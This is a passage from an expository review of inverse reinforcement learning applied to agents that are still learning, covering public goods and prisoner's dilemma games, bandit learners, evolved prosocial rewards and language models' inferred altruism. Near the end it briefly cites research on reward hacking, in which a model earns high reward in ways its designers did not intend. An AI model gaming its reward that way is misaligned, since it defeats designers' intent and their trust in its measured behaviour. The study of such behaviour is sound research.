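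Confusion about the payoffs seems a less likely explanation here than in the public goods game. A second mover who transfers 100 tokens has 100 fewer, and gets no return from a common pot that could obscure the loss. All the players had also answered the control questions correctly and practised against programs. Some may have understood from the start what matching cost and become less willing to pay it. Andreozzi and colleagues suggest that people in these experiments have to learn their own preferences as well as the game.

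*Punctuated decline of human cooperation* reports a similar decline outside the laboratory, in group lending, where borrowers depend on each other to repay. Cooperation fell over time and recovered at restarts, even though the setting rules out the usual explanations that people become more rational or strategic. The study suggests that predictable changes in people's psychological states matter more than researchers have recognised. If so, an observer who fits a single altruism weight to a whole series of choices may be averaging over a real change in how much the person was willing to give.

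## Inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning

Ordinary IRL fits one reward function to all of an agent's choices and assumes that the agent chose in the same way throughout. Applied to a learner, it treats early mistakes as preferences. Suppose a player in the keep-or-give game, with m = 0.4 and β = 3.38, is selfish throughout but at first thinks that giving and keeping are equally good. She starts by giving about half the time, gives less as she learns that it earns her less, and settles at 12%. Over her first 20 rounds she gives 25% of the time. An observer who knows β but assumes that she understood the payoffs from the start will infer an altruism weight of 0.23. The same observer would infer 0.45 from the earliest rounds alone, when she gave 45% of the time, and about zero from the last few.

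The observer could leave out the early rounds, but a slow learner may need more rounds than the experiment has. In Burton-Chellew and West's black boxes, players of the two difficult games still contributed more than a quarter of their coins after 40 rounds. Leaving out the early rounds would also discard useful evidence, because a learner's reaction to a result depends on whether she counts it as good or bad.

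When Stuart Russell introduced IRL to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later methods assumed an expert whose behaviour no longer changed, and researchers returned to Russell's question only around 2019.

### Simulating the learner under each candidate reward

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the most general procedure. The observer watches the agent attempt a task repeatedly and sees where it goes and what it does, but not the rewards it receives. The observer assumes a learning rule, which determines how the agent revises its estimates after each attempt, and a choice rule, such as the β formula, which turns those estimates into choices. The procedure then runs as follows.

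1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a starting probability. Set up one simulated learner for each candidate, all with the same initial estimates.
2. For each candidate, calculate how likely its simulated learner would be to take each action now.
3. Watch the agent's next attempt. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability that its simulated learner would have made the observed choices, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
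4. Work out what rewards the agent would have received in that attempt under each candidate.
5. Let each simulated learner update its estimates with those rewards, and return to step 2.

After n attempts τ<sub>1</sub>, …, τ<sub>n</sub>, the probability of a candidate reward R is

$$P(R\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\tau_i\mid R,\;\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{i-1})$$

Ordinary Bayesian IRL uses the same formula but omits the earlier attempts from the last term, because it assumes the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

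With Step 4, the observer doesn't need to see the rewards. If a player gave a unit and three partners gave too, the observer can calculate how much reward a selfish player and an altruist would each have got from that round, then compare how likely each would have been to do what she did next.

### Apples and bananas

Giles and Chan illustrate the procedure with an agent that prefers either apples or bananas and can take action A or action B. A usually produces an apple and B a banana, but the outcomes switch with probability ε. The observer starts with no idea which fruit the agent prefers and watches it choose twice.

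Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, with β = 1. A learner who initially values both actions at zero makes her first choice at random, so the observer learns nothing from it. Suppose she takes A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she now values A at 1 and B still at zero, and she takes A again with probability 73%. If she likes bananas, she values A at −1 and repeats it with probability 27%. If she repeats A, the observer's probability that she likes apples rises from 50% to 73%.

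None of these figures depends on ε, because she is reacting to the fruit she got. At ε = 0.5 her second choice still reveals her preference, even though her actions have no effect on the outcome. An agent that already knew how the actions work would have no reason to favour either one, so an observer could never learn from its choices which fruit it likes. At ε = 0 the informed agent reveals more than the learner, because an apple lover takes A 88% of the time and both of its choices count as evidence. At ε = 0.4 an informed apple lover takes A only 60% of the time, and the learner reveals more.

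The observer must see which fruit came out. At ε = 0.5, an observer who saw only the actions would know that the learner had repeated A, but not whether she was repeating a success.

### Tests on simulated learners

The same effect can separate rewards that reward shaping makes indistinguishable in an agent that has finished learning. Giles and Chan built an environment with four states and three actions, and chose four reward functions that lead an informed agent to behave identically. Watching such an agent did not change the probabilities the observer assigned to the four rewards. When the agent was still learning and β was 5, the probability of the true reward approached 1 within 500 attempts.

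The investor and the giver from the keep-or-give game show how this can happen. The investor gives because her partners contribute more in the next round, and the giver gives because she enjoys it. Once they know the game, both give 40% of the time. Suppose both are new to the game, value a kept unit correctly, and don't yet attach any value to what follows a gift. After her first gift, the giver has felt the pleasure of giving, so she values giving at −0.12 and gives 40% of the time. After hers, the investor has noticed only the loss of 0.6, so she gives 12% of the time until she learns that a gift makes the next round more profitable.

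Part of the extra information depends on knowing the learner's initial estimates of the rewards. If she starts by valuing everything at zero, adding 1 to every reward makes the first option she tries look better than the ones she hasn't, so she tends to repeat it. The same change wouldn't affect the behaviour of an agent that had finished learning. In these simulations the observer knew the learner's initial estimates. An observer who had them wrong could think she strongly preferred an option when she was repeating it only because it had turned out better than she expected.

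Giles and Chan also used a five-by-five grid with one hole and two squares that each gave a reward of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. This made 25 possible reward functions, so the true one had a starting probability of 4%. The agent sometimes slipped sideways when it moved. It learned by *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state and moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. At β = 2, the learner could reveal more about its reward than an informed agent. At β = 10, the informed agent revealed more because it made few errors and kept demonstrating a nearly ideal route.

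Giles and Chan then gave the observer the wrong model. When the observer assumed that a learner was already informed, the probability it assigned to the true reward had barely risen from its initial 4% after 181 attempts. The opposite mistake, treating an informed agent as a learner, did about as badly. In both cases the first attempts misled the observer most, and its inferences improved as the agent's behaviour approached what it expected. They see this as a reason to let people practise a task before recording their behaviour.

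Assuming the wrong value for a learning parameter did less harm than ignoring learning altogether, except in the most extreme mismatches. Giles and Chan varied the parameter λ, which sets how an agent evaluates an action. At λ = 0 the agent relies on its current estimate of the next state's value, as in Q-learning, and at λ = 1 it waits and adds up all the rewards that follow. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8.

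This is encouraging, but the range of errors was narrow. All of these learners started from zero, updated a table of estimates after each attempt, and chose by the β formula with a β the observer knew. A directional learner, who attends only to whether her last change improved her result, differs from them in much more than the value of λ.

In a further test with 16 possible rewards in randomly generated environments, one attempt by a learner revealed less about her reward than one attempt by an informed agent, but 200 attempts by a learner revealed more than 200 by an informed agent. An informed agent keeps repeating the same good solution, while a learner also shows how she reacts to many results that an informed agent would never encounter.

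### Learners that improve step by step

Other methods compare successive policies. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, gave the problem its modern form. They assume that the learner works out the long-run value of each action if she carried on with her present policy π<sub>1</sub>, then adopts a new policy π<sub>2</sub> by applying the β formula to those values. An observer who knows both policies, β, the discount factor γ and the effects of each action can calculate a reward that explains the change:

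$$R(s,x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\ln\pi_2(x\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,x)\,D(s')\Big]$$

D(s′) measures how far the policy changed in state s′. It is the average of ln(π<sub>1</sub>/π<sub>2</sub>) over the actions that π<sub>1</sub> would choose there. The inferred reward differs from the true reward only by reward shaping, so both lead to the same best policy.

In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues calculated a reward from the learner's two policies, which scored −19.7 and 0.72. They trained a new agent on that reward, and it scored 5.68, the highest score possible. The observer had worked out what the learner was trying to do after seeing only poor behaviour.

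They also tested learners that did not improve in the assumed way, and estimated each policy from 1,000 observed choices. The new agent still outscored two of these learners. When the learner was a Q-learner, the new agent scored 3.65 and the learner scored 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The method was less reliable with simulated robots. In three of four tasks, an agent trained on the inferred reward outperformed the learner's last observed policy. The method failed with Hopper, a one-legged robot that often falls over early in training. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. If so, it mistook the learner's early failures for preferences, which the method was designed to prevent.

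Their model also fits a public goods player poorly. It assumes that the learner already knows each action's immediate reward and only has to work out the later consequences. If a choice has no effect on later rounds, its long-run value doesn't depend on the player's policy, so the learner reaches her final behaviour in a single step. The model therefore can't produce contributions that fall over ten rounds as a player finds out what giving costs.

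Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, allow for more gradual learning. They assume that the learner adjusts her policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises her expected reward fastest. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as one's own money and other people's money. They then look for the weights that best explain the observed changes in her policy.

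Let ℓ be the log-odds that a player gives and p the probability itself. If she follows this rule in the keep-or-give game at m = 0.4, then after each round

$$\ell_{t+1}-\ell_t=\eta\,p(1-p)\,(-0.6+1.2a)$$

where η is her learning rate. Suppose she currently gives half the time. If she is selfish and η is 0.4, her log-odds fall by 0.06. If she has a = 0.4 and η = 2, they also fall by 0.06. An observer who doesn't know η can't tell these players apart. Even a known η would give only one equation for two weights, because giving always costs her 0.6 and brings the others 1.2. Ramponi and colleagues express this as a condition on a matrix, which must have full rank, meaning that the features have to vary independently in the data.

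A second game at m = 0.8 meets the condition. The selfish player's log-odds fall by 0.02, and the partial altruist's rise by 0.38. If each player's learning rate is the same in both games, the observer can calculate a from the two changes. Even if the rates differ, a player who starts giving more at m = 0.8 must have a above 1/12.

When Ramponi and colleagues knew the learner's policies, they could recover the reward weights of five areas in a grid world from a single learning step, provided they had enough data to estimate the effect of a small policy change. When they also had to estimate the policies, their method recovered the weights for four kinds of learner, only one of which was designed as a gradient learner. Jacq and colleagues' method failed with the gradient learner and needed more learning steps with two of the others.

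Ramponi and colleagues also recovered a useful reward for Hopper. But they gave their own method two well-chosen features, the distance moved and the effort used, while the rival method had to learn its reward with a neural network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which account of learning is better for Hopper, though it does show how much a few correct assumptions about the form of the reward can help.

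Choosing such features is hard when the observer doesn't know what the agent might care about. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the gradient learner but lets a neural network represent any reward function. It estimates the changing policy by treating each bundle of 15 successive attempts as if a single policy had produced them. A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ more.

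In a seven-by-seven grid, a new agent trained on the reward inferred from 5,000 attempts scored 57.8, about the same as the original learner's policy (57.5). The first 750 attempts were enough to infer the reward's general shape, although the estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited.

The observer had to see every state and action and know the learning rate, which had to be small. These conditions are reasonable for a computer program but not for a person in a laboratory. A public goods game often lasts ten rounds, so a bundle of 15 would be longer than the game.

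### Learners that explore

A *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, is a simpler setting in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards and can learn each option's average reward only by trying it. Work on bandits has concentrated on designing good learners, and *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that the inverse problem has received much less attention.

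An expert who always picks the best option reveals nothing about how far behind the others are. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, showed that a learner can reveal this through how long she keeps trying the others. In one method they studied, she tries every option in turn and drops one when its average falls too far below the best. The required gap shrinks as she gains experience. With T rounds in total, rewards between 0 and 1, and n tries of each remaining option, she drops an option when its average is lower than the best by at least

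$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

An observer who sees when she drops an option can therefore calculate roughly how much worse it is than the best one. If T is 10,000, an option she drops after 300 tries has an average reward about 0.50 below the best option's, and one she drops after 1,200 tries has an average reward about 0.25 below. Guo and colleagues derive a similar estimate for learners who choose the option with the highest average plus a margin for uncertainty.

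The more efficiently an agent learns, the less its behaviour reveals about the rewards of the options it rejects. Guo and colleagues prove that no observer can guarantee an average error below about 1/(16√n) when estimating the reward of an option that the learner tried n times. An efficient learner tries a bad option a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the minimum error requires four times as many tries, so an observer who has watched such a learner for 10,000 rounds would need to watch it for 10<sup>16</sup>.

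The observer also has to know how the learner decides. Suppose she tries options at random for a fixed period, then stays with whichever gave the best rewards. She will do well in the long run, but the observer can learn only which option she favours, because her random choices don't depend on the rewards. An observer who knows the general method but not the size of its margins can estimate the gaps only up to a common factor. The observer could say that one option is twice as far behind the best as another, but not how far behind either is.

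Guo and colleagues tested their estimates on artificial bandits and on 20 ways of charging a battery. They took the battery lifetimes from both real experiments and simulations. The estimates improved as the learner made more choices. The learner was again an algorithm they had chosen.

Two papers from 2026 clarify how much an observer's inferences depend on the kind of learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first assumes only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then learn only her best action. The proof uses a learner who picks the first option every time. She has no regret whether only that option is valuable or all the options are equally good, so an observer can't tell which is true. This is consistent with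 the results of Guo and colleagues, who assume much more about how the learner explores.

The second learner they consider follows the β formula with estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. The observer can infer how much the options differ in reward by counting how often the learner chooses each one over the whole series and treating those frequencies as an informed agent's. Early mistakes distort the answer, but later choices eventually outweigh them. The observer at the start of this section, who inferred a = 0.23 from 20 rounds, used this method. If the same player plays another 180 rounds and gives 12% of the time, the estimate falls below 0.05.

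The method therefore works while the agent is still learning, but the learning doesn't improve the inference. It needs a known, constant β and far more rounds than most public goods games have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold for random rewards, which matters here because a player's earnings vary with what her partners do.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim at a different quantity, the learner's current beliefs about the options. They argue that without additional information, her choices can reveal nothing else about the rewards. They study learners who choose an option x with probability

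$$q_x=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\kappa}{\sigma_x}\right)$$

Here μ<sub>x</sub> is how good she thinks the option is, σ<sub>x</sub> is how uncertain she is, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer knows her initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are, he can calculate σ<sub>x</sub> from how often she has tried each option. He can then invert the formula in each round to find the difference she perceives between two options.

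The calculation becomes unreliable when she has nearly settled on one option. Suppose there are two options, v is the normal distribution function, and both uncertainties are 0.5. If she picks the worse option 49% of the time and the observer estimates 50%, the inferred difference between the options is wrong by 0.025. If she picks it 1% of the time and the observer estimates 2%, the inferred difference is wrong by 0.27. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which she is still exploring.

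They also assume that the observer can estimate her choice probabilities in every round. This is possible for a program that can be run many times from the same point, but a person makes each choice once. The result describes what she believes she gains from an option, which in the keep-or-give game combines her altruism with her beliefs about the payoffs, which may be wrong.

### Inferring an altruism weight from a learner

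To apply Giles and Chan's procedure to altruism, the observer uses the player's own payoff plus a times the others' combined payoff as the reward, and takes different values of a as the candidates. In the keep-or-give game with N = 4 and m = 0.4, let g be 1 if the player gives and 0 if she keeps, and let G be the number of partners who give. The two payoffs are then

$$\pi_{\text{own}}=1-0.6g+0.4G \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{others}}=3+1.2g+0.2G$$

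Suppose she learns by comparing the last round in which she gave with the last round in which she kept. Her comparison depends on luck, because different numbers of partners may have given in the two rounds. The table shows how often she would give in the next round. The selfish player has β = 0.68, and the altruist has a = 0.4 and β = 3.38, so both would give 40% of the time once they understood the game.

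| Her last two experiences | Selfish player | Altruist who sees everyone's payoffs | Altruist who sees only her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave when all three partners gave, kept when none did | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| Gave and kept when equally many partners gave | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| Gave when no partner gave, kept when all three did | 23% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

No amount of data at m = 0.4 could separate the selfish player from the informed altruist once they had finished learning. While they are learning, their reactions to lucky and unlucky rounds separate them in that one game. If L<sub>lucky</sub> and L<sub>equal</sub> are the log-odds of giving in the first two rows, then

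$$a=\frac{L_{\text{lucky}}+L_{\text{equal}}}{2L_{\text{lucky}}-3L_{\text{equal}}}$$

The observer doesn't need to know β, provided it stays the same. For the altruist who sees everyone's payoffs, the log-odds are 4.46 and −0.41, which gives a = 0.4.

In the last column, she can't see how the others did. She cares about them as much as before, but she can learn only from her own earnings, so she behaves exactly like a selfish player with β = 3.38. Her log-odds in the first two rows are 2.03 and −2.03, and an observer who assumes she saw everyone's payoffs will calculate that a = 0. More rounds would make the observer more confident of this wrong answer. An observer who knows what she saw will realise that every value of a predicts the same choices, and will leave the probabilities of those values unchanged. The same is true of a black-box treatment.

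A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a result of zero. Someone who learns only from her own earnings could not produce the pattern in the middle column, whatever her β. But the pattern in the last column could come from either a selfish player or an altruist who never saw the effect of her gifts.

An observer who knows what appeared on a player's screen may still not know whose earnings she attends to. A player can work out her partners' payoffs from their contributions if she understands the rules, and she may ignore payoffs she is shown. The observer can treat "attends only to her own earnings" and "attends to everyone's" as separate candidates, each combined with every value of a. This doubles the number of simulated learners, and some combinations will remain indistinguishable.

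The useful evidence also runs out if she averages over all her past rounds instead of comparing the last two. Good and bad luck then even out, and both players approach 40% whatever has just happened.

### Assuming a learning rule

The figures in the table depend on her learning by trial and error. A belief learner works out that giving costs her 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, regardless of how many of them give. If she has a = 0.4 and β = 3.38, she gives 40% of the time in all three rows. The experiments with people don't show which rule is right, and different players may follow different ones.

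Giles and Chan suggest treating the learning rule as another unknown and assigning a probability to each rule in a family. Three rules and 25 rewards would require 75 simulated learners, which is manageable. But the family has to be limited, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave about decision processes in general. If the candidates include a selfish player who counts 40% of what the others receive as her own, no series of choices in this game can distinguish her from an altruist with a = 0.4.

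*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the connection between behaviour and reward from data instead of assuming it. This requires examples of behaviour with known rewards, which are easy to produce with artificial agents. With people, an experimenter could pay for performance in tasks that affect nobody else, but would have to assume that people learn about others' payoffs in the same way as they learn about their own.

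The observer can also avoid modelling the learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from an upper limit on how much each agent loses by not behaving optimally, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose a player gives 40% of the time at m = 0.4. If she loses at most 0.12 a round by her own standards, a is between 0.25 and 0.67. If she may lose up to 0.24, a is between 0 and 0.83. The method needs no assumption about why she errs, but a limit high enough to allow for a confused selfish player leaves almost every value of a possible. The observer also needs some basis for choosing the limit, which would have to be higher for a beginner.

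All of the tests described here used simulated learners, even when the tasks or data came from real applications. Giles and Chan call for experiments with people and say they don't yet know whether their model describes human learning well. The feedback experiments with public goods games would be a good place to start, because the experimenters recorded every choice and controlled what each player saw. An observer could fit the competing models of learning to the early rounds and compare how well they predict the later ones. Accurate predictions would support the assumed learning rule, but they would not by themselves confirm the inferred altruism weight, because nobody knows the players' true values.

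## Checking the inference on artificial agents with known rewards

A recovery test checks whether the inference can recover an altruism weight programmed into an artificial agent. The test uses artificial agents because an observer can never know a person's true weight. The observer builds agents with known rewards, has them play the planned games for the planned number of rounds, and applies the inference to their choices alone. Repeating this many times shows how often the inference is correct. The test needs no participants, so the observer can run it before collecting data and change the design if the test fails.

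### Four agents in two games

Suppose the observer plans to run the keep-or-give game in groups of four, with 20 rounds at m = 0.4 and 20 at m = 0.8, and then calculate a and β from the two giving rates. This method assumes that the agents understand the payoffs throughout. The observer tests it on selfish agents (a = 0) and prosocial agents (a = 0.4), each in an informed version and a learning version, all with β = 3.38.

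At the start of each game, the selfish learner overestimates its return by a factor of 2.2. The prosocial learner knows what giving costs but doesn't realise at first that the others gain. After every round, each learner's remaining error shrinks by a tenth. The figures in the table are illustrative calculations, not experimental results, and assume 20 agents of each kind, or 400 choices per game.

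| Agent | True a | Gives at m = 0.4 | Gives at m = 0.8 | Inferred a | Estimates within 0.05 of the true a | Inferred a, last five rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, informed | 0 | 12% | 34% | 0 | about 99% | 0 |
| Prosocial, informed | 0.4 | 40% | 93% | 0.40 | about 99% | 0.40 |
| Selfish, learning | 0 | 22% | 65% | 0.17 | under 1% | 0.07 |
| Prosocial, learning | 0.4 | 25% | 73% | 0.22 | under 1% | 0.33 |

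The method makes selfish learners look somewhat prosocial and prosocial learners look much less prosocial than they are, so a true difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.05. The observer should count errors separately for each kind of agent, because an overall success rate of 50% would hide that the method is nearly always right about informed agents and nearly always wrong about learners.

The inference can also be overconfident. The estimate for the selfish learners has a standard error of only about 0.013, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.19 and excludes the true value of zero. The observer can detect this problem by counting how many of the intervals contain the true value, which should be about 95 in 100.

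Using only the last five rounds brings the estimates closer to the truth but roughly doubles the sampling error. The order of the choices is more informative. At m = 0.8, the selfish learners' rate of giving falls from 93% to 44% over the 20 rounds, while the prosocial learners' rate rises from 34% to 89%. Averaging over the rounds discards these trends, but a method that simulates the learner under each candidate reward would use them.

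An inference method that assumes a particular learning rule would easily pass a test on agents that learn by that rule. The observer should therefore also test it on agents that break its assumptions, such as directional learners, agents drawn to the middle of the range and agents that dislike inequality. Even then, passing doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a real player, who may resemble none of the agents tested.

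### Selfish algorithms that learn to cooperate

An agent that learns only from its own payoff and ends up cooperating is a particularly hard test case. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies when such agents cooperate. In its main example, two programs repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1.5 and the other loses 0.2.

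Each program sees what both did in the previous round, which is its state s. For every state and action x, it keeps an estimate q of the long-run value, and after each round it updates the estimate for what it just did:

$$q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,q(s,x)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\sum_y\pi(y\mid s')\,q(s',y)\Big]$$

Here r is the program's own payoff, s′ is the new state, η is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The rule is similar to Q-learning, but it averages over the program's possible next actions instead of assuming the program will take the best one. The program picks the action with the higher estimate, except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it explores by choosing at random. The rule does not use the other program's payoff.

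Barfuss and Meylahn found only one strategy that robustly sustains cooperation between two such programs. It is called *win-stay, lose-shift*, and it cooperates if both programs did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two programs can keep to it only if they care enough about the future:

$$\gamma>\frac{2(T-1)+\varepsilon(1-S-T)}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

T is the payoff for defecting alone, 1.5, and S is the payoff for cooperating alone, −0.2. Without exploration, the condition is γ > 0.5. A program that defects gains 0.5 immediately, but both programs then defect in the next round, so it loses 1 before cooperation resumes. Exploration keeps interrupting cooperation and makes it less valuable, so the threshold rises to 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3.

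Mutual defection is also stable, so the programs do not always learn to cooperate. With γ = 0.99 and perfect information about each other's current strategy, they learned to cooperate from at most 40 to 50% of starting points, and only if η and ε were below about 0.1. When they learned from samples of actual play, the share rose above 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that chance fluctuations dislodge the programs from other strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Learning to cooperate took on the order of 100,000 rounds at best, far more than any experiment with people includes.

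An observer who treated each round as a separate game would mistake the program's cooperation for altruism, as with the investor who gave to encourage her partners. The program gives up 0.5 and its partner gains 1.2, which the observer would take to imply an altruism weight of at least 0.42. Cooperating isn't a mistake either, since the program would lose more by defecting than it would gain. An altruist would also cooperate here, so the observer can't tell from the program's cooperation whether its reward is prosocial.

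Pairing the program with a partner that doesn't respond to its moves can fail as a control if the program has stopped learning. Suppose the observer freezes a trained program that cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the previous round. With a partner that always cooperates, it will keep cooperating, even though defecting would now earn it 1.5 a round instead of 1. With a partner that always defects, it will cooperate every other round and lose money each time it does. To tell this habit from altruism, the observer has to let the program continue learning with its new partner and see whether it starts to defect.

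The timing of observation can matter too. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes transient cooperation among learners that use the β formula, so an observer who stopped watching early could mistake it for a settled preference.

### Comparing algorithms with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 25 if both defected and a reward R of 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector received 50 and the other player received 12. The discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which for people was the probability of another round.

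For each version, Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms until their strategies stopped changing or they reached a billion rounds. They compared the results with those from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants. Under the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. The gap was largest at R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%.

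At a discount factor of 0.95 and R = 40, people cooperated 27 percentage points more often than the algorithms, but 2 points less often than algorithms that explored much more during training. At R = 48, the difference went from 28 points more often to about 4 points less often. A programmer can therefore raise a selfish algorithm's rate of cooperation from well below the human rate to slightly above it without changing its reward. In several other versions of the game, however, more exploration reduced cooperation.

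Under the standard settings, people may cooperate more than the algorithms for reasons other than kindness. People come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience in cooperating, whereas these algorithms start from nothing. The human data also include rounds in which people were still learning, while the algorithms had finished learning. The version with R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.5 gives a cleaner comparison, because there even the threat of permanent defection can't make cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested player. People cooperated about 8% of the time in that version and the algorithms never did, so kindness and confusion together have to account for that 8%.

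People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. People mostly used tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or grim trigger, which stops cooperating after a defection. Many algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift, but others learned a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call *win-shift, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. When two algorithms with this strategy play each other, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

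This cooperation is a mistake, judged by the algorithm's own reward. When both have just defected and the partner is about to cooperate, the algorithm would receive 50 by defecting but only R by cooperating. Both would defect in the following round whatever it did, so by cooperating it gives up 50 − R with no later gain.

Kasberger and colleagues explain how two selfish learners can learn this strategy. While both are defecting, each one's estimate of the value of defecting may fall below its largely untested estimate for cooperating. If both switch at about the same time, each receives R, which reinforces cooperating. The strategy disappeared when the algorithms trained with changing partners in larger groups.

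The observer can't assume that cooperation between selfish learners is profitable, or that it is a mistake. With artificial agents, the observer can find out by holding the partner's strategy fixed and calculating whether the agent could earn more by defecting. With people, the observer has to estimate the partner's strategy, so the answer will be less certain.

### Learners that evolve prosocial rewards

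A learning algorithm's reward can also include more than its own payoff. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) asked whether natural selection would produce such rewards in animals that learn by trial and error. In their model, pairs of individuals repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Each individual inherits four numbers, one for how rewarding it finds each possible outcome. It learns from these internal rewards, but how many offspring it has depends on the material payoffs it receives.

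An individual can therefore enjoy cooperating even when it gets less food by doing so. If that enjoyment leads it to get more food over its lifetime, the enjoyment will spread. In this model, behaviour can reflect both learning and a prosocial preference, because the inherited rewards determine what an individual learns to do.

Two broad types of reward succeeded in the simulations. The first produced conditional cooperators, who found mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant, so they could learn to cooperate with willing partners and defect against selfish ones. The second was selfish and accounted for about 15 to 20% of the simulated time. Purely other-regarding individuals, who enjoyed every outcome in which they cooperated, did poorly on their own because, in a simplified analysis, any of the three other types could invade a population of them. When pairs interacted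 for only ten rounds, selfish rewards were the most common whatever the ratio of b to c, because conditional cooperators had too little time to learn to defect against selfish partners.

Dridi and Akçay then restricted the internal reward to a formula based on the two players' payoffs:

$$u=\pi_{\text{own}}+w\,(\pi_{\text{own}}+c+2)(\pi_{\text{other}}+c+2)+a\,\pi_{\text{other}}+v\,|\pi_{\text{own}}-\pi_{\text{other}}|$$

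Once the benefit of cooperation was high enough relative to its cost, w rose to about 0.5 on average, so individuals came to value outcomes in which both players did well. But a, the direct weight on the partner's payoff, and v, the weight on inequality, both stayed negative on average.

An observer who looked only at a would conclude that these individuals dislike their partners' success. Suppose that c = 1 and w = 0.5, and leave inequality aside. One more unit for the partner is then worth 3.5 + a to an individual who earns 4, and 1 + a to one who is exploited and loses 1. Since a can't fall below −1 in the model, the value of the partner's gain is positive in the first situation and never negative in the second. An observer who fits a single constant altruism weight will get different estimates in different games, even with plenty of data and an agent whose reward never changes.

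Cooperation rates would mislead the observer too. As these other-regarding rewards evolved, mutual defection became rarer and it became more common for one player to cooperate while the other defected, but mutual cooperation didn't increase. Depending on luck during learning, two individuals with identical rewards that match the signs of the material payoffs can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A recovery test on such agents needs many runs for each reward, because one pair's final behaviour may be unrepresentative.

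### Two kinds of learning in language models

Learning also complicates inferring the preferences of a large language model, but it takes a different form. Training adjusts the model's parameters using huge amounts of text and, usually, feedback on its answers, and it has normally ended before the observer's game begins. The parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but the model's choices can still adapt because the text it responds to includes the record of earlier rounds.

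A model's parameters stay the same even if it contributes less and less over ten rounds. It may be adapting to its partners or reproducing the decline in human experiments described in its training text. An observer can separate the effect of the conversation from the model's starting tendencies by comparing its first-round choices in many new conversations with its choices after different histories.

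A reward function inferred from these choices summarises how the trained model behaves in the game. It may differ from the reward used in training, just as the frozen win-stay, lose-shift program behaves like an altruist towards an unresponsive partner although it was trained only on its own payoff. Some research tries to infer the training objective itself. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using IRL to examine what models learn from human feedback, and *IR$^3$* (2026) applies a form of IRL to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

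### Inferring altruism from a language model's choices

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated social preferences and decision errors together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three two-player games lasting one to five rounds: a public goods game, a game in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid the risk of a shared loss, and a game in which they drew on a common resource that they could exhaust.

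Abels and colleagues' utility function includes the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. Altruism is a share from 0, where only the model's own payoff counts, to 1, where only its partner's does. At 0.5 both payoffs count equally, which corresponds to a = 1. Besides these preferences, they estimated choice sensitivity, how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last choice and how often it chooses at random.

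They also came close to running a recovery test by instructing the models to adopt 24 profiles, such as caring only about their own money or only about their partner's. The average altruism share estimated from the games was 0.052 when the intended share was 0, and 0.929 when it was 1. The method can therefore distinguish strongly selfish instructions from strongly altruistic ones.

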